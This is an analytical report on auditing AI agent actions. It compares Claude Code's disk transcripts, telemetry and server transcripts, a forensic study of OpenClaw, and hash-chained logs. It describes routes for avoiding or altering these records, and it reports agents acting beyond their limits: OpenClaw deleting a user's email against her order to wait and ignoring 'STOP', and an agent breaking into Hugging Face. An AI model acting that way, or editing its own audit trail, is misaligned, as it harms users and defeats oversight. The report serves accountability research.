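| | Disk transcript | Telemetry | Server transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The harness | The harness | Anthropic |
| When it starts | By default | After somebody sets up a collector | Once an Enterprise organisation enables the Compliance API |
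| Who can alter it | The user, or any program running as the user | Whoever controls the collector | Only Anthropic |
| Who can prevent it | The user, by deleting the file | A developer, unless an administrator locks the setting | The organisation, or a developer who uses a route it does not cover |
| How long it lasts | 30 days by default for Claude Code | As long as the organisation chooses | Six years by default, or 30 days in organisations set up for US health-privacy law |
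| What it omits | Probably no plan or cloud route, since the harness writes it locally | Cowork on individual plans | Every plan except Enterprise, sessions that use an API key or another company's cloud, and sessions with zero data retention |

The disk transcript can lose material without anyone tampering with it. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists several faults repaired in April. Claude Code could fail to save messages that the user typed while the agent was working, so an instruction such as "leave the 2024 file alone" might be missing. It also gave no warning when it failed to write the transcript, for instance because the disk was full. Until version 2.1.89, setting the retention period to zero days stopped Claude Code from saving any transcripts, also without warning. A gap in a transcript from early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that somebody removed something.

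Telemetry is harder for a user to alter once it has left the laptop. The harness sends it in a standard format called OpenTelemetry to a collector, a program that receives and stores the events. But Anthropic documents that even if an administrator locks the collector's address, a developer can turn the events off unless the administrator also locks a separate setting. A settings file inside a downloaded project can turn them off too.

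Events can also go missing by accident. Anthropic's *Monitoring* warns that if a company restricts Cowork's network access and forgets to allow the collector's address, the network filter silently drops the events. Claude Code and Cowork appear to keep working when events don't reach the collector, unlike sudo when it loses its log server.

Anthropic builds the server transcript from the requests the harness already sends to its model. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, this requires no extra software on the laptop and collects nothing beyond those requests. Customers can read the transcript but cannot edit or delete it through the API. This protects the transcript from the user and the employer, but not from Anthropic, which would have a stake in a dispute about its product.

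A developer can avoid the server transcript by signing in with an API key from Anthropic's developer console, or by reaching the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. Administrators can limit which providers Claude Code may use. Unattended runs seem especially likely to be missing from the server transcript, because scripts often use API keys. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a `--bare` option for scripted runs that disabled ordinary account sign-in and required an API key.

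The organisation can also affect what an investigator can retrieve. If it shortens its retention period, Anthropic's API immediately stops returning older messages, although Anthropic still stores each message for the period that applied when the message was captured. An organisation that manages its own encryption key can make the transcripts unreadable by disabling the key. Someone in a dispute with the organisation would want both settings to stay unchanged until the dispute ended.

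### One command in each record

Suppose ana's employer has an Enterprise plan with telemetry and the Compliance API turned on, and ana is using Claude Code in Manual mode. She types "tidy up the reports folder". At 14:02:11 the harness sends her request to the model, which returns a tool call containing `rm reports/2024.csv`. Ana chooses "Yes" at the prompt, and the file disappears at 14:02:19. A second later, the harness sends the model the conversation with the command's result. The times are invented, but the fields follow Anthropic's documentation.

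| Detail | Disk transcript | Telemetry at default settings | Server transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Full text | Its length | Full text |
| The command | `rm reports/2024.csv` | Only the tool's name, Bash | `rm reports/2024.csv` |
| The approval | No field an auditor can rely on, since the format changes between versions | "user_temporary", meaning a one-off "Yes" or a grant for the session | No field |
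| The result | As the harness saved it | Success, duration and size | As the harness sent it |
| When the file disappeared | The time on the result's entry | The time of the result event, 14:02:19 | Some time between 14:02:11 and 14:02:20 |

By default, telemetry records that a shell command ran but not which one, so it would score badly on Nian and colleagues' measure of record fidelity. An administrator can use another setting to add the command text, or an auditor can find the command in one of the transcripts. Each tool call has an identifier that should be the same in all three records, so the auditor can match ana's approval in the telemetry to the `rm` command in the server transcript.

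The times in the server transcript are less precise than they look because Anthropic gives every message from one request the time of that request. If ana had left the prompt open overnight and approved it in the morning, the transcript would show the command in the evening and the result the next day. If her laptop had lost its connection at 14:02:19, the result might never have reached Anthropic. The transcript would then show the model's deletion request but not whether the deletion happened.

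### What the server transcript can establish

The server transcript is most reliable as evidence of what the model asked for, because Anthropic's own servers produced the model's replies. Suppose ana deletes the file herself, adds a false reply proposing the deletion to the disk transcript, and then resumes the session. The harness would send the false reply to Anthropic as part of the conversation's history. Anthropic marks a reply in that history `client_asserted` if it cannot match it to one it captured, so the server transcript should reveal the addition, while the disk transcript alone would not.

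The same check can help Ana. If she says the model proposed the command and her employer suspects she made this up, an unmarked reply in the server transcript is good evidence for her.

The transcript is weaker evidence of what the command did. In Anthropic's sample transcript, the result of a tool call has no warning mark, and the documentation says the absence of a mark means "verified content captured by the Claude API". For a result, Anthropic can verify only that it received the text from the harness. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts do not show "what occurred on the device". When the model runs a script, for example, the transcript includes the command and whatever the script printed, but not the files it deleted. Only a record made by the operating system could supply that information.

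Telemetry depends on the harness in the same way. Origin notes that OpenAI has also built OpenTelemetry logging into its agents, which emit the logs themselves. An error in the harness's account of a command could therefore appear in the disk transcript, the telemetry and the server transcript, so the three are not independent evidence even when they agree.

The server transcript can also mislead an auditor about who gave an instruction. It stores a project's instruction file in the same role as the user's messages, and may do the same with skills, which are reusable sets of instructions. A sentence that appears to come from ana may therefore come from a file written by a colleague. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* promises "one audit trail with every session attributable to an individual user", but Anthropic can verify only which account signed in.

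If the agent read a note in the folder telling it to delete old files, the transcript should include the note's text before the command, which is a large improvement on sudo's log. But a hostile instruction in a PDF or an image would appear only as a placeholder. The transcript never includes the model's reasoning, but it does include any text the model addressed to the user before acting. Anthropic cuts each tool result to 10,000 bytes by default, though an auditor can request up to about one megabyte.

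Anthropic uses the label `not_captured` both when it has no content for a message and when its data-handling policies withhold the content. An empty message therefore does not prove that Anthropic stored nothing, and a court might have to ask the company.

### Who or what approved the command

None of this shows whether ana approved the deletion. An auditor needs the telemetry event `tool_decision` for that, because its `source` field records where the decision came from. The field has six possible values, and some mean different things in an unattended run started with `claude -p`. In the table, a hook is a check that a user or administrator has attached to the harness.

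| Value | In an interactive terminal session | In an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A rule, the permission mode, the classifier or an earlier grant decided without a prompt | The same, or the harness refused because nobody could answer |
| `hook` | A hook decided | The same |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved the call once or for the session | That choice, or a later call it covers |
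| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | That choice, or any later call that matches the saved rule |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | That choice, or a match with the user's saved rule against the action |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the prompt | The same, or somebody interrupted a pending request |

Suppose Ana chose "don't ask again" for a deletion command in June, and a scheduled job runs the same command in December while she is asleep. The event would be logged as `user_permanent`, as if she had just made the choice. In an interactive session, the same saved rule would have produced `config`. An auditor therefore has to find out how the session started before relying on the word "user".

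Cowork's events use the same six values. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, they show whether each action was approved manually or automatically. But every Cowork event lists the terminal type as "non-interactive", even if someone is sitting in front of the desktop app, so that field cannot show whether anyone was present.

The value `config` is so broad that it gives little information by itself. A deletion that the classifier reviewed and one that ran in bypassPermissions mode would both have it. Since version 2.1.301, the event has also recorded the permission mode and any classifier verdict, which separates those two cases. The record also distinguishes a command that the classifier classified as unsafe from one that the harness refused because the classifier was unavailable, though a partial failure can still appear as an ordinary block.

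The event still does not record which rule blocked a call. Claude Code versions 2.1.307 to 2.1.311 sent a separate safety event that could include the reason for a decision and the settings file the rule came from, but Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.312. To find out whether the company's policy or the user's own rule stopped an action, an auditor may now have to reconstruct the settings from that day.

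Suppose a rule says that a person must approve every deletion. To check whether ana's deletion complied, an auditor needs the command from the server transcript and the "Yes" from the telemetry. At default settings, neither record is enough alone. Together they show that somebody accepted the prompt in ana's session, but not that ana read it.

### The missing approval event

In early 2026, a user reported that Claude Code version 2.1.42 never sent the `tool_decision` event in unattended runs (`claude -p`). With the same settings, an interactive session sent both `tool_decision` and `tool_result`, the event that follows a completed call, while the unattended run sent only `tool_result`.

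The user rated the problem as minor because the result event repeats the decision and its source, which is a fair judgement for calls that ran. But current versions of Claude Code send no result event for a call they refuse. If version 2.1.42 behaved the same way, the telemetry did not record refusals in unattended runs, and someone reading the log could not have seen the kind of retry that Nian and colleagues want a record to expose.

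Anthropic has probably fixed the fault, since its current documentation describes in detail how the event behaves in `claude -p` runs, including the values it carries when the harness refuses a call because nobody can answer a prompt. The changelog lists no fix in versions 2.1.49 to 2.1.114, released between 19 February and 18 April. An auditor working with telemetry from early 2026 should check the version number before concluding that an unattended agent attempted nothing forbidden.

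A Cursor customer reported a similar problem in the forum thread *Hooks afterAgentResponse / afterAgentThought not firing in headless CLI*. When the customer ran the agent unattended, the hooks for capturing its responses and reasoning did not run. A reply pointed out that the same data was available in the program's output stream. Two reports are too few to show that vendors generally neglect unattended runs, but missing records matter more in those runs than in interactive sessions because no user was watching who could fill in what the log missed.

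### Secrets, staff and six years of storage

A more complete record is also riskier to keep. If the agent at PocketOS had been Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with the Compliance API on, Anthropic's server transcript would have kept the Railway token for up to six years, because credentials and personal data are not masked in it. If PocketOS had also added command text to its telemetry, its collector would have received a copy of the token too.

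Replacing the token would make those copies harmless, but somebody would first have to realise that the agent had read it. Vendors could store a fingerprint of each credential instead of the credential itself. An investigator could still compare fingerprints to tell which token the agent used, but a thief who obtained the transcript could not use the token. This would work for credentials the harness can recognise, but less well for a password in the middle of a sentence.

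For employees, the records are also a form of surveillance. Cowork's telemetry always includes the user's email address, and the server transcripts include whatever an employee typed, whether or not anything went wrong. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* tells staff that their organisation's Primary Owner can request their data through exports. A compliance reviewer who wants only ana's local sessions has to list the sessions of every user the access key covers, because the list can't be filtered by user. Deleting a conversation may not delete the record of it. When an employee deletes one in Claude's add-ins for Word and Google Docs, for example, the server transcript remains until its retention period ends.

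Some of this data has little to do with accountability. Claude Code's telemetry can record how long a developer was active at the keyboard, separately from how long the agent worked. A manager could use that figure to compare staff, but it would rarely help explain a deletion.

Anthropic's telemetry now leaves out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator asks for them. Some older versions of Claude's desktop app sent this content from Cowork when the administrator had set no policy, so some companies may hold conversations that they never chose to collect.

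Keeping records for six years helps in a dispute that surfaces late, after Claude Code has deleted the transcript on disk. But the details that best settle who did what take up little space: the command, its identifier, the permission mode, the source of the approval and the reported result. Anthropic's defaults favour the bulkier and more intrusive material. An Enterprise customer that enables the Compliance API gets years of conversation with no approval field. It gets the approvals only if it also sets up a collector.

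A vendor could keep a short decision record for years and the full conversation for a few months. That would better protect staff and their credentials, and would be enough for many disputes about approval. But once the conversation had expired, the remaining records would not show an investigator that the instruction to delete came from a file the model had read.

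## A forensic examination of OpenClaw

Many users of local agents, unlike some of Anthropic's Enterprise customers now, have no copy of the transcript on someone else's server, so after an incident an investigator has to work from whatever the agent left on the user's disk. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) catalogued those traces for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They believe theirs is the first forensic study of such an assistant.

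People install OpenClaw on their own computers and can give it instructions through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. OpenClaw's harness, called the gateway, runs continuously in the background. The agent can run shell commands, send email, control a web browser and manage a calendar.

OpenClaw can also act without receiving a new message. It runs scheduled jobs, works through periodic tasks listed in `HEARTBEAT.md`, and starts sub-agents, which are temporary helpers that take on part of a task. It also keeps notes about its user and loads some of them into later conversations. An action may therefore come months after the request that led to it, or without any request.

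### Comparing the disk before and after

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to find out where it might store data. They installed the version from early February 2026 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux. They saved an image of the disk, performed one action (such as sending the agent a message or having it start a sub-agent), and saved another image. Software compared the two images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and compared the contents with what they had typed.

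The method reliably finds where OpenClaw stores things because the researchers knew exactly what they had done between the two images. An investigator has to reason from a file back to its cause, and one file can have several possible causes. A new entry in the list of scheduled jobs might come from a user's request, the agent's own decision or someone editing the list by hand.

The study covers files on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine the computer's main memory or network traffic, and did not test how long the traces survive in ordinary use.

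### What OpenClaw leaves behind

In the version studied, OpenClaw kept nearly everything in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home folder. The main exception was the runtime log.

| Record | Location | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | `agents/<id>/sessions/` | Messages, tool calls, results, and any reasoning the provider returned | The user's account can edit them |
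| Scheduled jobs | `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs/` | What each job should do, and when it ran | The steps of a run may be in a separate transcript |
| Sub-agent register | `subagents/runs.json` | Which tasks the agent handed over, and when | OpenClaw may remove entries at once or after about an hour |
| Configuration backups | `openclaw.json.bak` and numbered copies | Earlier models, messaging channels and permissions | They give only an approximate history |
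| Runtime logs | `/tmp/openclaw/` | The start and end of each tool call | OpenClaw deletes them after 24 hours |

The transcript is the most detailed of these. The result of a shell command, for example, may include an exit code and a duration. If a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes the transcript from the index and adds "deleted" and the time to its filename, but doesn't erase it. The session disappears from the program's list, but someone who examines the disk can still read the transcript and see when the user deleted the session.

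Sub-agent transcripts can mislead a reader about who gave an instruction. When the main agent delegates a task, OpenClaw stores the instruction in the sub-agent's transcript under the role "user", as if a person had typed it. To identify the real source, an investigator has to find the main agent's call that started the sub-agent.

The dated configuration backups help to establish what the agent could do on a given day. An investigator can check the last backup made before the incident for the agent's model and permissions. The transcript can help to rebuild old versions of the agent's notes, because it records what the agent read from and wrote to them.

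The runtime log is the most urgent record to preserve because OpenClaw removes old log files when it starts. An investigator who restarts the program may therefore destroy evidence. Copying the disk before restarting avoids this.

Gruber and Hilgert group all these records under five headings: how the agent reasons, what it is configured to be, what it knows, whom it communicates with and what it does. They tested the headings against published studies of two other systems, and every trace fitted under one of them. The ChatGPT mobile app is not an agent, so it provides only a weak test. The comparison with Microsoft's AutoGen framework is more informative. An earlier team had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions from AutoGen, partly because its developers had phased out runtime logging.

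The catalogue of file locations was out of date within months. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, transcripts are now in a database, and the old text files remain only as archives or for import. OpenClaw's *Logging* gives a new location for the runtime logs, inside `.openclaw`, and the program still deletes them after 24 hours. An investigator who looks for transcripts at the old path on a current installation may find none and wrongly suspect that somebody deleted them. The configuration file records which version last changed it, so it is a sensible place to start.

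OpenClaw now keeps an audit ledger, which the February catalogue does not include. OpenClaw's *Audit history* says the ledger records the agent's runs and tool actions by default and makes these records available for 30 days. The ledger leaves out commands and output, so it could show that an agent ran a shell command at 14:02:19 but not that the command deleted a file. The documentation tells readers to treat the ledger "as evidence of what was recorded, not as proof of what happened". A crash or a full queue can lose entries, and the agent keeps running anyway.

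### When the log and the transcript disagree

The runtime log and the transcript both contain the identifier of each tool call. Suppose, in an invented case, that an investigator copies ana's disk on the evening of the deletion and finds these entries:

| Time | Runtime log | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | call-17 | call-17, `ls reports` |
| 14:02:19 | call-18 | No entry |
| 14:02:24 | call-19 | call-19, `ls reports` |

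If a call appears in the log but not in the transcript, the agent apparently made it, and Gruber and Hilgert treat the gap as a possible sign of tampering. They published a tool that looks for such gaps automatically. A call that appears only in the transcript is much weaker evidence of tampering, because OpenClaw may have deleted the log.

An examiner has to rule out innocent explanations. The missing call may be in a sub-agent's transcript or in a session the user deleted, or a crash could have stopped OpenClaw from saving the entry. Even if somebody did remove it, the gap doesn't show who did, and it may not show what the command was. Ana or any program running under her account could have edited the file. That includes the agent, since its own tools can modify its transcript, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out.

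For the same reason, a log and a transcript that agree are only modest evidence that nobody changed either. Comparing them is most useful for catching someone who edited one and forgot the other. Because of the 24-hour limit, this is usually possible only if somebody copies the disk within about a day. With the new ledger, an investigator has 30 days to compare its list of tool actions with the transcript. But OpenClaw warns that "absence of a row proves nothing", so only an action that appears in the ledger but not in the transcript would be suspicious.

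### From a deletion back to its origin

After finding the tool call that deleted `reports/2024.csv`, the investigator reads backwards through the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert treat this as interpretation. It describes how the existing pieces of evidence relate but produces no new evidence.

In the simplest case, a message from ana comes shortly before the call. If she wrote through Telegram, OpenClaw stores her name, username, numerical user ID and the time with the message. These details identify the Telegram account but not who was holding the phone. The phone should have its own copy of the conversation, which the investigator can compare with the transcript. A user who types into a terminal leaves no such copy.

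If no message precedes the deletion, the history of scheduled jobs may contain a run that started at 14:02. The investigator then has to find out who created the job. Gruber and Hilgert count scheduled runs without a preceding message as an indicator of autonomy. This is a reasonable measure of how closely anyone was supervising, but a poor guide to who made the decision. If ana wrote "delete old reports every Friday" in June, a deletion in December carries out her instruction, although no recent message mentions it. If the agent set up the job itself after a vague remark about clutter, the same entry has a different meaning.

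The remaining possibility is that the agent acted on a note in its memory, a periodic task or its own earlier reasoning. The investigator again has to ask who wrote the note, because it may contain something Ana asked the agent to remember, something the agent inferred, or text it copied from a web page.

An action can also have more than one origin. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. In ana's case, the question of who caused the deletion might likewise have two answers, because the decision to delete something could have come from her request and the choice of `2024.csv` from a note in the folder.

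Liu and colleagues also tested whether software can do this tracing. Their best system identified the right source for 64.5 per cent of questions, compared with 60.4 per cent for the strongest frontier model they tried. That could help an investigator decide where to look in a long transcript, but the system is wrong more than a third of the time, which is too often to rely on in a dispute. They state that they trace an action through the visible history, which differs from finding its cause inside the model.

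### Four grades of autonomy

Gruber and Hilgert propose to place each action on a scale with four grades. The examples here are invented.

- **Directly instructed by the user:** ana writes "delete reports/2024.csv".
- **Interpretively derived from an ambiguous instruction:** ana writes "tidy up the reports folder", and the agent deletes the file.
- **Autonomously initiated by the agent:** nobody mentions the folder, and the agent deletes the file during a periodic check because the disk is nearly full.
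- **Indeterminate:** the surviving records do not settle the matter.

The scale has no obvious place for instructions from a third party. If a web page told the agent to delete the file, the user did not ask for the deletion, but calling it the agent's own initiative would hide the page author's role. An investigator would do better to record the source of the instruction separately from how much the agent had to interpret it. The study also does not test whether two examiners would give the same action the same grade.

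In February 2026, Summer Yue, whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes as Meta's AI alignment director, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent began deleting email in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the conversation, in which one command includes a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

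Yue says her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of a long session, which lost her instruction to wait. If so, the model may have been working from a text about clearing out an inbox that didn't mention asking first. Deleting old messages is a plausible reading of such a text, which suggests the grade "interpretively derived".

An examiner who compares the deletions with what Yue wrote would reach a different result. Her instruction unambiguously forbade the action, so "autonomously initiated" fits better. The two examiners can agree on every fact and still choose different grades, because one compares the action with what the model received and the other with what the user said. Yue's own words seem the right standard for deciding whether she was at fault, but the text the model received matters more for finding the defect in the product.

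The transcript could help test Yue's explanation. Gruber and Hilgert found that it marks where compaction took place, and current versions of OpenClaw also store the summary. If the summary omitted the instruction to wait and deletions followed, that would be good evidence for her explanation. The AI Incident Database attributes the explanation to Yue herself.

Later deletions in the same incident may deserve a different grade from the early ones. The screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m. and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. OpenClaw can queue incoming messages while the agent is busy. If the model had received the order to stop before it produced the next command, a vague instruction could no longer explain that command. If the message was still in the queue, the fault lay in how the harness delivered it. The message's timestamp alone would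 not distinguish these cases, so the investigator would need a record of when the harness passed the message to the model.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

The Yue case depends on what context the model received. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw assembles the full context for each request from the conversation, the instruction files, the agent's notes and the available tools, but does not store it. It sometimes saves a report of which files it included and how many characters each contributed, but that report may cover only the latest request.

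The investigator can try to rebuild the context from files on the disk, but those may have changed since. The transcript records edits the agent made with its own tools, but not edits the user made in a text editor, so a file that contained the instruction "never delete anything" on Monday might have contained something else on Friday. Modification times may show that a file changed, but not what it contained before.

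The record of the model's reasoning is also incomplete. As with Codex, the disk often holds only a summary and encrypted data, because OpenClaw can save only what the provider returns. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but they cite research showing that reasoning models often leave cues that shaped their answers out of their stated reasoning.

Running the agent again does not fill these gaps. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same actions under conditions as fixed as they could make them, the traces differed. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to `HEARTBEAT.md`. They attribute the differences to chance in the model's output, slight changes in context as notes and files change, and outside services that do not always give the same replies. The folders, configuration files and credential stores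 stayed the same across runs, but the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the notes it wrote varied.

An investigator who looks only for a scheduled job could therefore miss a reminder in another file. The variation also limits what a reconstruction can prove. Suppose an agent deletes the report in 5 per cent of runs when ana asks it to tidy the folder. If an expert repeats the request 20 times, the chance of seeing no deletion is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so failing to reproduce the deletion would be poor evidence that ana was lying. A deletion in one of the 20 runs would show that the agent can behave this way, but not that it did so on the day in question. Both results are also informative only if the expert has reproduced the original context, which the missing records make hard to establish.

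Records made at the time therefore matter more for agents than for ordinary software, which an expert can often rerun on the same input with the same result. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) similarly defines a trustworthy agent record as one that guarantees the inputs and outputs logged when the agent acted, but not that a second run will reproduce them.

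### Hidden instructions and unknown owners

An investigator with ana's disk can at least read the agent's instruction files, unlike someone who sees only the agent's actions, such as the owner of a website it visits. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that such an observer cannot tell an agent's own choice from an instruction its operator gave in private.

The argument uses posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, the operator could have told the agent to write about that topic, in that style and at that time, and everything an observer can see would be the same. Better detection software would not help, because the two cases differ only in something the observer never sees.

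Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture. They collected 370,737 posts from 46,872 agents, but the posts cannot test it, since the researchers do not know the true value of z for any of them. The argument also establishes less than it may seem to. It shows that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(z=1 | X) / P(z=0 | X) = [P(z=1) / P(z=0)] × [P(X | z=1) / P(X | z=0)].

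If agents of a certain kind almost never delete a database unprompted, P(X | z=0) is small and a deletion gives some reason to suspect an instruction. The other terms are hard to estimate because operators can write almost any instruction and few publish theirs.

They allow one partial exception. If an agent reacts to an unexpected event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted alone, while a slow reaction proves nothing. Even a fast reaction may not settle a dispute about responsibility, because it rules out only an instruction written after the event. The operator could have left a general one beforehand, such as "delete any invoice that arrives from this address".

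Zerhoudi and colleagues note that access to an agent's instructions could partly resolve the problem, and a forensic copy of the disk provides much of that access. OpenClaw keeps its instruction files, schedule and configuration where an investigator can read them. The problem remains only where those records are incomplete, for example because somebody edited a file outside the agent.

The victim of an attack by an agent may not know whose disk to examine. In 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations converged. Chocron and colleagues propose a method for finding the account behind an agent that uses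 a model on a provider's server.

An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. The simplest marker is an unusual reference number in a support message. When the agent reads the message, its harness sends the text to the model, so the number should appear in the provider's logs. The investigator gives the provider the marker and a narrow time window. The provider searches the sessions active in that window and finds the account, without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

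In Chocron and colleagues' experiments with cooperative operators, the search recovered every reference number planted in a conversation. For operators who may try to avoid detection, they use combinations of features such as topic and tone, which survive rewording better but can also occur by chance. At one setting, the search found 96.4 per cent of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, there would be about 150 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter setting cut the false matches to 0.2 per cent, or about 20, but found only 79 per cent of marked conversations. The researchers rightly present a match of this kind as a lead for further investigation.

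The method depends on an honest provider that keeps logs, and it does not cover models that run on the operator's own hardware. The agent must also normally still be active, because the investigator has to place the marker before the agent reads it. Most importantly for Ana, the method identifies only the account behind the agent. Everyone already knows that the agent on her laptop was hers, but they dispute whether she or the agent chose to delete the file. A match in the provider's logs would not by itself answer that.

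### "The agent did it, not me"

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha (2026) takes a two-part question for such cases from earlier work by Schneider and Breitinger: did an AI system cause the event, and if so, what triggered it? A user who blames the agent for the deletion needs the answers to show that the agent carried it out and that the user did not tell it to.

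When the agent shares ana's account, the operating system's log usually won't show even whether she or the agent acted, and neither will the log of a remote service that receives her key. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends credentials that name both the person and the agent. Without them, investigators have to rely largely on the agent's own records.

| Evidence | Would support ana's defence | Would weaken it |
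|---|---|---|
| A tool call for the deletion | It appears at the right time, with a successful result | It is missing from a transcript, log and ledger that otherwise seem complete |
| Earlier requests | None concerned the file, or one forbade deletion | She asked for the deletion, or for a scheduled job that would cause it |
| Text the agent had read | A web page or note from someone else called for the deletion | Only her own messages and files came before it |
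| Instruction files | They had not changed for weeks | Somebody changed them outside the agent shortly before the deletion |
| What she could see | OpenClaw did not display the command | She approved it, or replied to a message that described it |
| Copies elsewhere | Her phone has the same messages as the transcript | Her phone has an instruction that the transcript lacks |

The row about what ana could see matters because the transcript contains more than the user saw. When a model marks its reasoning with tags, as Gemini does, OpenClaw forwards only the final text and hides the reasoning and tool details, so a command in the transcript doesn't prove that ana knew about it. In Yue's case, the commands did appear in the chat, so she could object while the deletions were still going on.

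A missing tool call is strong evidence against the defence only if the investigator has checked that the agent could not have acted indirectly. For example, the agent might have started a script at 13:50 that deleted the file 12 minutes later. The transcript would then contain the command that started the script, but no tool call at 14:02:19. Another program could also have started the agent, as the malicious versions of Nx did, in which case neither ana nor the agent chose the task.

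Ana also controls most of the evidence. If she were guilty, she would have a motive to change the transcript and the access to do it, so a transcript that clears her is weaker evidence when it comes only from her own disk. It is stronger if it matches the messages on a colleague's phone, the model provider's logs or a remote server's record of the same request. The same caution applies when a vendor blames the user based on records its own software wrote.

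OpenClaw's newer audit records avoid presenting a guess about identity as fact. According to OpenClaw's *Audit records*, the program does not infer who a person is from a device, a display name or a shared credential. If the optional identity records are on and someone starts the agent from the command line, the record shows that the run began locally, leaves the person blank and labels the run "unattributed". This leaves an investigator without a name, but it is more honest than entering "ana" because the laptop is hers. OpenClaw also keeps each approval decision for 30 days and uses different codes for a prompt that a reviewer refused and one that nobody answered in time.

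Even a successful defence settles only who chose the action. Ana may still have been careless in giving the agent access to the folder or in ignoring earlier mistakes, and the vendor may have made the deletion too easy. The rules of evidence govern how a court should treat gaps in the records, but the reason for a gap should count. If Ana went on using OpenClaw for a week before anyone complained, the program would have automatically deleted the runtime log from the day of the deletion, so the missing log would not suggest that she had something to hide.

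## Hash chains, signatures and recorders outside the agent

Comparing OpenClaw's runtime log with its transcript exposes an edit only if the editor left one of the two files unchanged. A hash chain can expose an edit within a single file. Microsoft lists a tamper-evident log among its aims for agents on Windows, but such protection is still rare. Nian and colleagues found it in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

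### A chain of three records

A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and a small change gives a completely different one. The function is also designed so that nobody can find a second text that matches a given fingerprint. If r_i is record number i and H is the hash function, each link in the chain is

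h_i = H(h_{i−1} || r_i)

where || means joining two pieces of text end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record up to that point. Here are the three records from ana's afternoon, with invented four-character fingerprints:

| i | Record r_i | Stored fingerprint h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11, `ls reports` | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:19, `rm reports/2024.csv` | 94ab |
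| 3 | 14:02:24, `ls reports` | 2d60 |

An auditor checks the log by recalculating each fingerprint and comparing it with the stored one. Suppose ana changes the deletion to `ls reports/2024.csv`. The auditor joins the previous fingerprint, 7c1e, to the changed record and calculates e035, but the file contains 94ab, so the check fails. If ana also replaces 94ab with e035, the check fails one line later, because the fingerprint of e035 joined to r_3 is 51f8 and the file still contains 2d60.

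A failed check does not prove that anyone tampered with the log. A program that saves the file with its fields in a different order also changes the fingerprints, even though every fact stays the same. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, therefore prescribes one exact way of writing out each record before hashing it.

### What the check cannot detect

Ana can get past the check by replacing 2d60 with 51f8 as well. The hash function is public and needs no password, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain from any point onwards. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median of about 48 microseconds to process one event in its hash-chained recorder. At that speed, rebuilding a log of 10,000 records would take about half a second.

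Cutting records off the end is even easier. If ana removes r_3 and its fingerprint, the two remaining records still pass. If the deletion had been the agent's last action, she could remove its record without recalculating anything.

The check also passes if the harness never recorded the deletion, because the chain would run from one `ls reports` to the next with a correct fingerprint for each. Finally, the check passes if a record was false when it was written. The harness could write "approved by ana" without having displayed a prompt, and the fingerprint would still match the text.

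Bindschaedler and colleagues tested part of this by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With the hash chain alone, their checker detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten. It missed those at the last event because each record holds the fingerprint of the one before, and no record follows the last. Adding a separate fingerprint for each batch of 100 events raised detection to all ten. These changes must have left the later fingerprints alone, since the chain by itself would not have exposed someone who recalculated them. In another test, they created a second, internally consistent version of the log, which they could detect only by comparing it with fingerprints published elsewhere.

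### Signatures and erased keys

With digital signatures, the recorder signs each record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Ana cannot rebuild a signed chain without the private key. But if the harness signs records on her laptop under her account, she and the agent can probably both find the key. Hood (2026) proposes that whoever operates the log should sign the records, so that an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. This works when the operator is a separate company or department, but on a personal laptop the operator may be Ana herself.

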